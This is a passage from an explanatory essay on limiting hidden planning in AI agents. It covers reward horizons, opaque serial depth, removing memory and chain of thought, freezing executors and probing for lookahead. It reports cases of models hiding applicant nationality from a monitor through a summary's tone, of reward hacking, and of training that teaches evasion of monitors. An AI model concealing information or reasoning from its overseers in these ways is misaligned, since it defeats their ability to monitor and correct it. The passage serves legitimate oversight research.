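| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.000001 | 3 steps |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.12 | 21 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.82 | 229 steps |

An agent can pursue rewards beyond its effective horizon. With γ = 0.9, it will wait 21 steps for a large enough reward, and longer for a larger one.

Lowering the discount factor also doesn't remove the benefit of planning, because the executor still has a reason to find good routes. When the only reward is at the doorway, every discount factor γ between 0 and 1 ranks the top gap above the bottom one. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 shrinks the top route's value from 0.59 to about 0.03 and the bottom route's from 0.39 to about 0.002. Small errors in the estimates can then hide which route is better, which can make the executor worse at its job.

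A strict cut-off is cleaner, but it matters where the cut-off falls. Farquhar and colleagues consider a window of M steps, beyond which rewards have no direct influence on an action. Each later action has its own window, which reaches further ahead. Because an early action has to suit what the agent will do next, rewards beyond the first window can still affect it indirectly. A cut-off at the subgoal avoids this problem because the windows for all actions on the way to the doorway end there.

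Hiding the task reward removes the executor's incentive to prepare for the lift while heading for the doorway, but an executor that learned by imitating whole journeys may prepare anyway. Hiding later subgoals removes information it could use to prepare, but it can still mostly predict the next subgoal if the planner nearly always follows "reach the doorway" with "reach the lift". Neither measure stops the executor from planning a route to its current subgoal.

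### Measuring hidden computation

A designer could instead give the network too little computation to plan. The relevant quantity is *serial depth*, the number of operations that must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but the serial depth is three, because four pairs can be added at the same time, then two pairs, then one.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose measuring *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of operations between points that people can read. If each token a language model writes counts as readable, this is the depth of a single pass through the network. They calculated upper limits of 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter one.

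If widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, low-depth circuits cannot solve general planning problems as the problems grow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore expect a network of limited depth to struggle to do much planning in one pass.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refine the measure by specifying which outputs count as readable. An output qualifies if the model first learned to produce it from material people understand, such as text or code, and if nobody has since expanded it to carry other kinds of data. For a standard transformer with L layers, activations of width d and an input of S tokens, the depth is roughly

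L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 40 layers, a width of 4,096 and an input of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 40 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 3,280. Doubling the width adds only 160, but changes in how the network runs can add far more:

| How the model runs | Serial depth between readable outputs |
|---|---|
| One pass for each token | 3,280 |
| The whole network repeats five times for each token | 16,400 |
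| 1,000 reasoning steps in activations instead of text | 3,280,000 |

Sheffield and colleagues report that no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet Astra's reasoning is much harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. Sheffield and colleagues say that greater depth could be the cause, but that the actual cause is unclear.

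A depth limit has to cover every path that information can take. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) describes a model that repeats its layers up to ten times for each token but has only five storage slots for the results. The sixth repetition overwrites the first slot, where the next token's first repetition can read the new result. Hidden computation can then continue from token to token, growing deeper as the text gets longer, even though no token gets more than ten repetitions.

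This measure is appealing because a company or regulator can calculate it before training, from the design alone. For the same reason, it doesn't show what a network has learned. If developers train a model to do several reasoning steps in one pass, the measured depth stays the same. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also note that a huge lookup table could reproduce the behaviour of a much deeper system, which is why their definition limits the circuit's size. Even with that limit, an ordinary network of low depth could still use cached plans.

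### How shallow would an executor have to be?

Finding a route on a small map takes very little serial depth. Path relaxation, which Myers and colleagues used to correct stored distances, could in principle also run inside a network before each move. On the delivery robot's floor, each round would add two distances for each of the 22 possible waypoints and keep the smallest sum. The additions can run in parallel as one step, and finding the smallest of the 22 sums takes five more sequential steps, so each round has a depth of 6. The first round covers routes of two moves, and each later round doubles that length, so four rounds, with a total depth of 24, are enough for the ten-move detour.

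Three simple layers of 64 units also have a depth of 24 under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' counting rules. A network would have to be much wider than that to hold the 10,648 sums in each round, and training would have to discover the method, but depth would hardly be the obstacle. The same calculation on a map with 1,000 squares has a depth of 110, a small fraction of the limit for even the smallest Gemma 3 model. The complexity argument is about how difficulty grows in general planning problems, and finding a route through one building is an easy case.

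Skilled movement seems to need at least as many layers as planning does. In the experiments with very deep goal-reaching networks, a simulated humanoid walked upright with 16 layers but not with 4. In the memoryless Sokoban network, planned box routes became clearer over roughly the first ten blocks. The two networks are too different for an exact comparison, but they provide no evidence that a network can be deep enough to walk yet too shallow to plan. An executor that works from camera images also needs layers to recognise the doorway before it can act.

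A designer could avoid this problem by moving perception out of the executor. A separate system would process the camera image, and the executor, a small controller, would receive only the robot's joint angles, its speed and the direction of the next waypoint. It could balance and steer, but it would have no map to search for a route. The planner would then have to supply waypoints that the robot can reach without working out a detour.

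### Removing memory and scratchpads

Memory lets a network spread a search over several moves. If the Sokoban agent's memory were erased after every move, it could not store a plan for later and would have only nine layer updates to compute each move. A network could still plan afresh within each pass, since Leela's network looks ahead without any memory of earlier moves.

An executor without memory can also leave information for itself in its surroundings. The loan model decided without access to the original application, but it had hidden the applicant's nationality in its own summary. A robot could do the same by leaving a box in a particular place, if its training rewarded that. Erasing memory therefore works better with a reward that ends at the subgoal. But it also makes the robot forget any warning signs it has passed.

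A language model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, is a form of memory that people can read. Removing it limits the model to what it can compute in one pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that written steps allow a kind of sequential computation that transformers, especially shallow ones, otherwise lack. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on Multi-Step Reasoning* proves that, for a broad class of tasks made of linked steps, a model that goes straight from question to answer needs exponentially more training examples. However, *Time-for-Accuracy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that longer reasoning helps mainly when it adds useful sequential computation, so the loss from removing it varies.

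Removing an executor's scratchpad also makes oversight harder. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want systems to do a lot of sequential reasoning, as long as people can read it. Without a scratchpad, an executor plans less overall, but any planning it still does happens in its activations, where it is much harder to find. Letting the executor plan in writing may be better if the aim is to know what it is planning.

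### Freezing the executor

Freezing an executor's weights stops training from changing them, so a designer can deploy exactly the network that was tested. But the network keeps any lookahead it has already learned. On the box-pushing grid, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always used the camera trick. The agent unlearned the trick in about as many steps as it needed to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. If they had frozen the first policy, it would have kept the trick, so any restraint on training has to be applied before the weights are frozen.

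A component that is still learning can exploit a frozen one. In a variation on the loan experiment, a frozen model made each decision, and the result of that decision was used as the approval for the summary. The model that wrote the summaries soon learned to convey nationality through their tone, and the frozen model's decisions followed that tone. Nobody had trained the frozen model to take part, and it responded to negative wording as it always had.

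In the original experiment, one model did both steps. During ordinary training, it first learned this simple trick. The two steps then adapted to each other, and the model became better than a frozen decision-maker at using its own hints. Freezing one part prevents this mutual adaptation but not the trick. In a robot, a planner that keeps learning from the task reward could find subgoals that look harmless on the list but make the frozen executor do something else that helps the task.

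Freezing an executor's weights doesn't stop its activity from changing, so a recurrent executor can still build up a plan in its memory while it works. Some newer designs, known as test-time training, update a model's weights during use, and Sheffield and colleagues count those updates as hidden computation. Freezing also limits what the executor can do, as HIRO's harder tasks showed, because a frozen executor cannot learn movements that the task requires only at a later stage.

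### What a clean inspection would establish

Once the weights are fixed, researchers can probe the network and edit its activations. Suppose they test the delivery robot's executor on 300 floors and find no sign that it prepares for what lies beyond the doorway. If the floors are a random sample of those it will encounter and the method detects every case, they can be 95 per cent confident that the executor prepares for what lies beyond the doorway on fewer than 1 per cent of floors. If the method detects only half of the cases, that limit rises to 2 per cent.

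So the strength of a clean result depends on how often the method misses lookahead that is present, and testing this executor alone can't show that. Researchers could train a second executor with the same architecture on whole journeys, where preparing for the lift would help. If the probes and edits find lookahead in the second network but not in the first, that is some evidence that the first doesn't look ahead, but if they find nothing in either, the clean result is very little evidence.

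Even a good result applies only to similar floors and to the kinds of plan the method can detect. A probe for arrows on a map could miss a plan that the network represents as places at future times. The result wouldn't apply to a larger network that replaced this one, as the Gemma models' rhymes illustrate. It also doesn't rule out stored values that favour long-term consequences.

Developers who find unwanted lookahead may want to penalise it in training. Farquhar and colleagues warn that ordinary reinforcement learning against a monitor can teach a system to evade the monitor, and the same could happen with a probe. Their loan experiment shows that a monitor can miss hidden information, but not that the penalty caused the hiding. In one run, they accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still conveyed nationality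 through tone. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality from the start.

### Using the restraints together

Several weak restraints can be more effective together. Suppose the delivery robot's reward ends at the doorway, its executor receives one subgoal at a time, the system erases its memory at each handover, and the designers freeze its weights after testing. The executor might still compare routes to the doorway, but it would have no reward for preparing for the lift, no direct information that the lift comes next, and no internal memory to keep a plan for it in. The overseer's list of subgoals would then be a much better guide to what the robot is working towards, and that is most of the split's safety benefit.

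There is little direct evidence that such designs reduce bad behaviour. In *The Horcrux*, Sahoo and Junkin (2025) built a small system with a planner, a coordinator and executors, and made its subtasks open to inspection. They report 34 per cent less reward hacking when the system divided tasks into 12 to 25 steps. But they tested it on only 50 examples, and they acknowledge that the number of steps is only correlated with the improvement.

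The drawbacks of these restraints also add up. A designer who would accept planning within a subgoal can choose which drawbacks to accept, but ruling out internal planning entirely requires an executor too simple to find its own way around a wall and a planner that never sets subgoals that require this.
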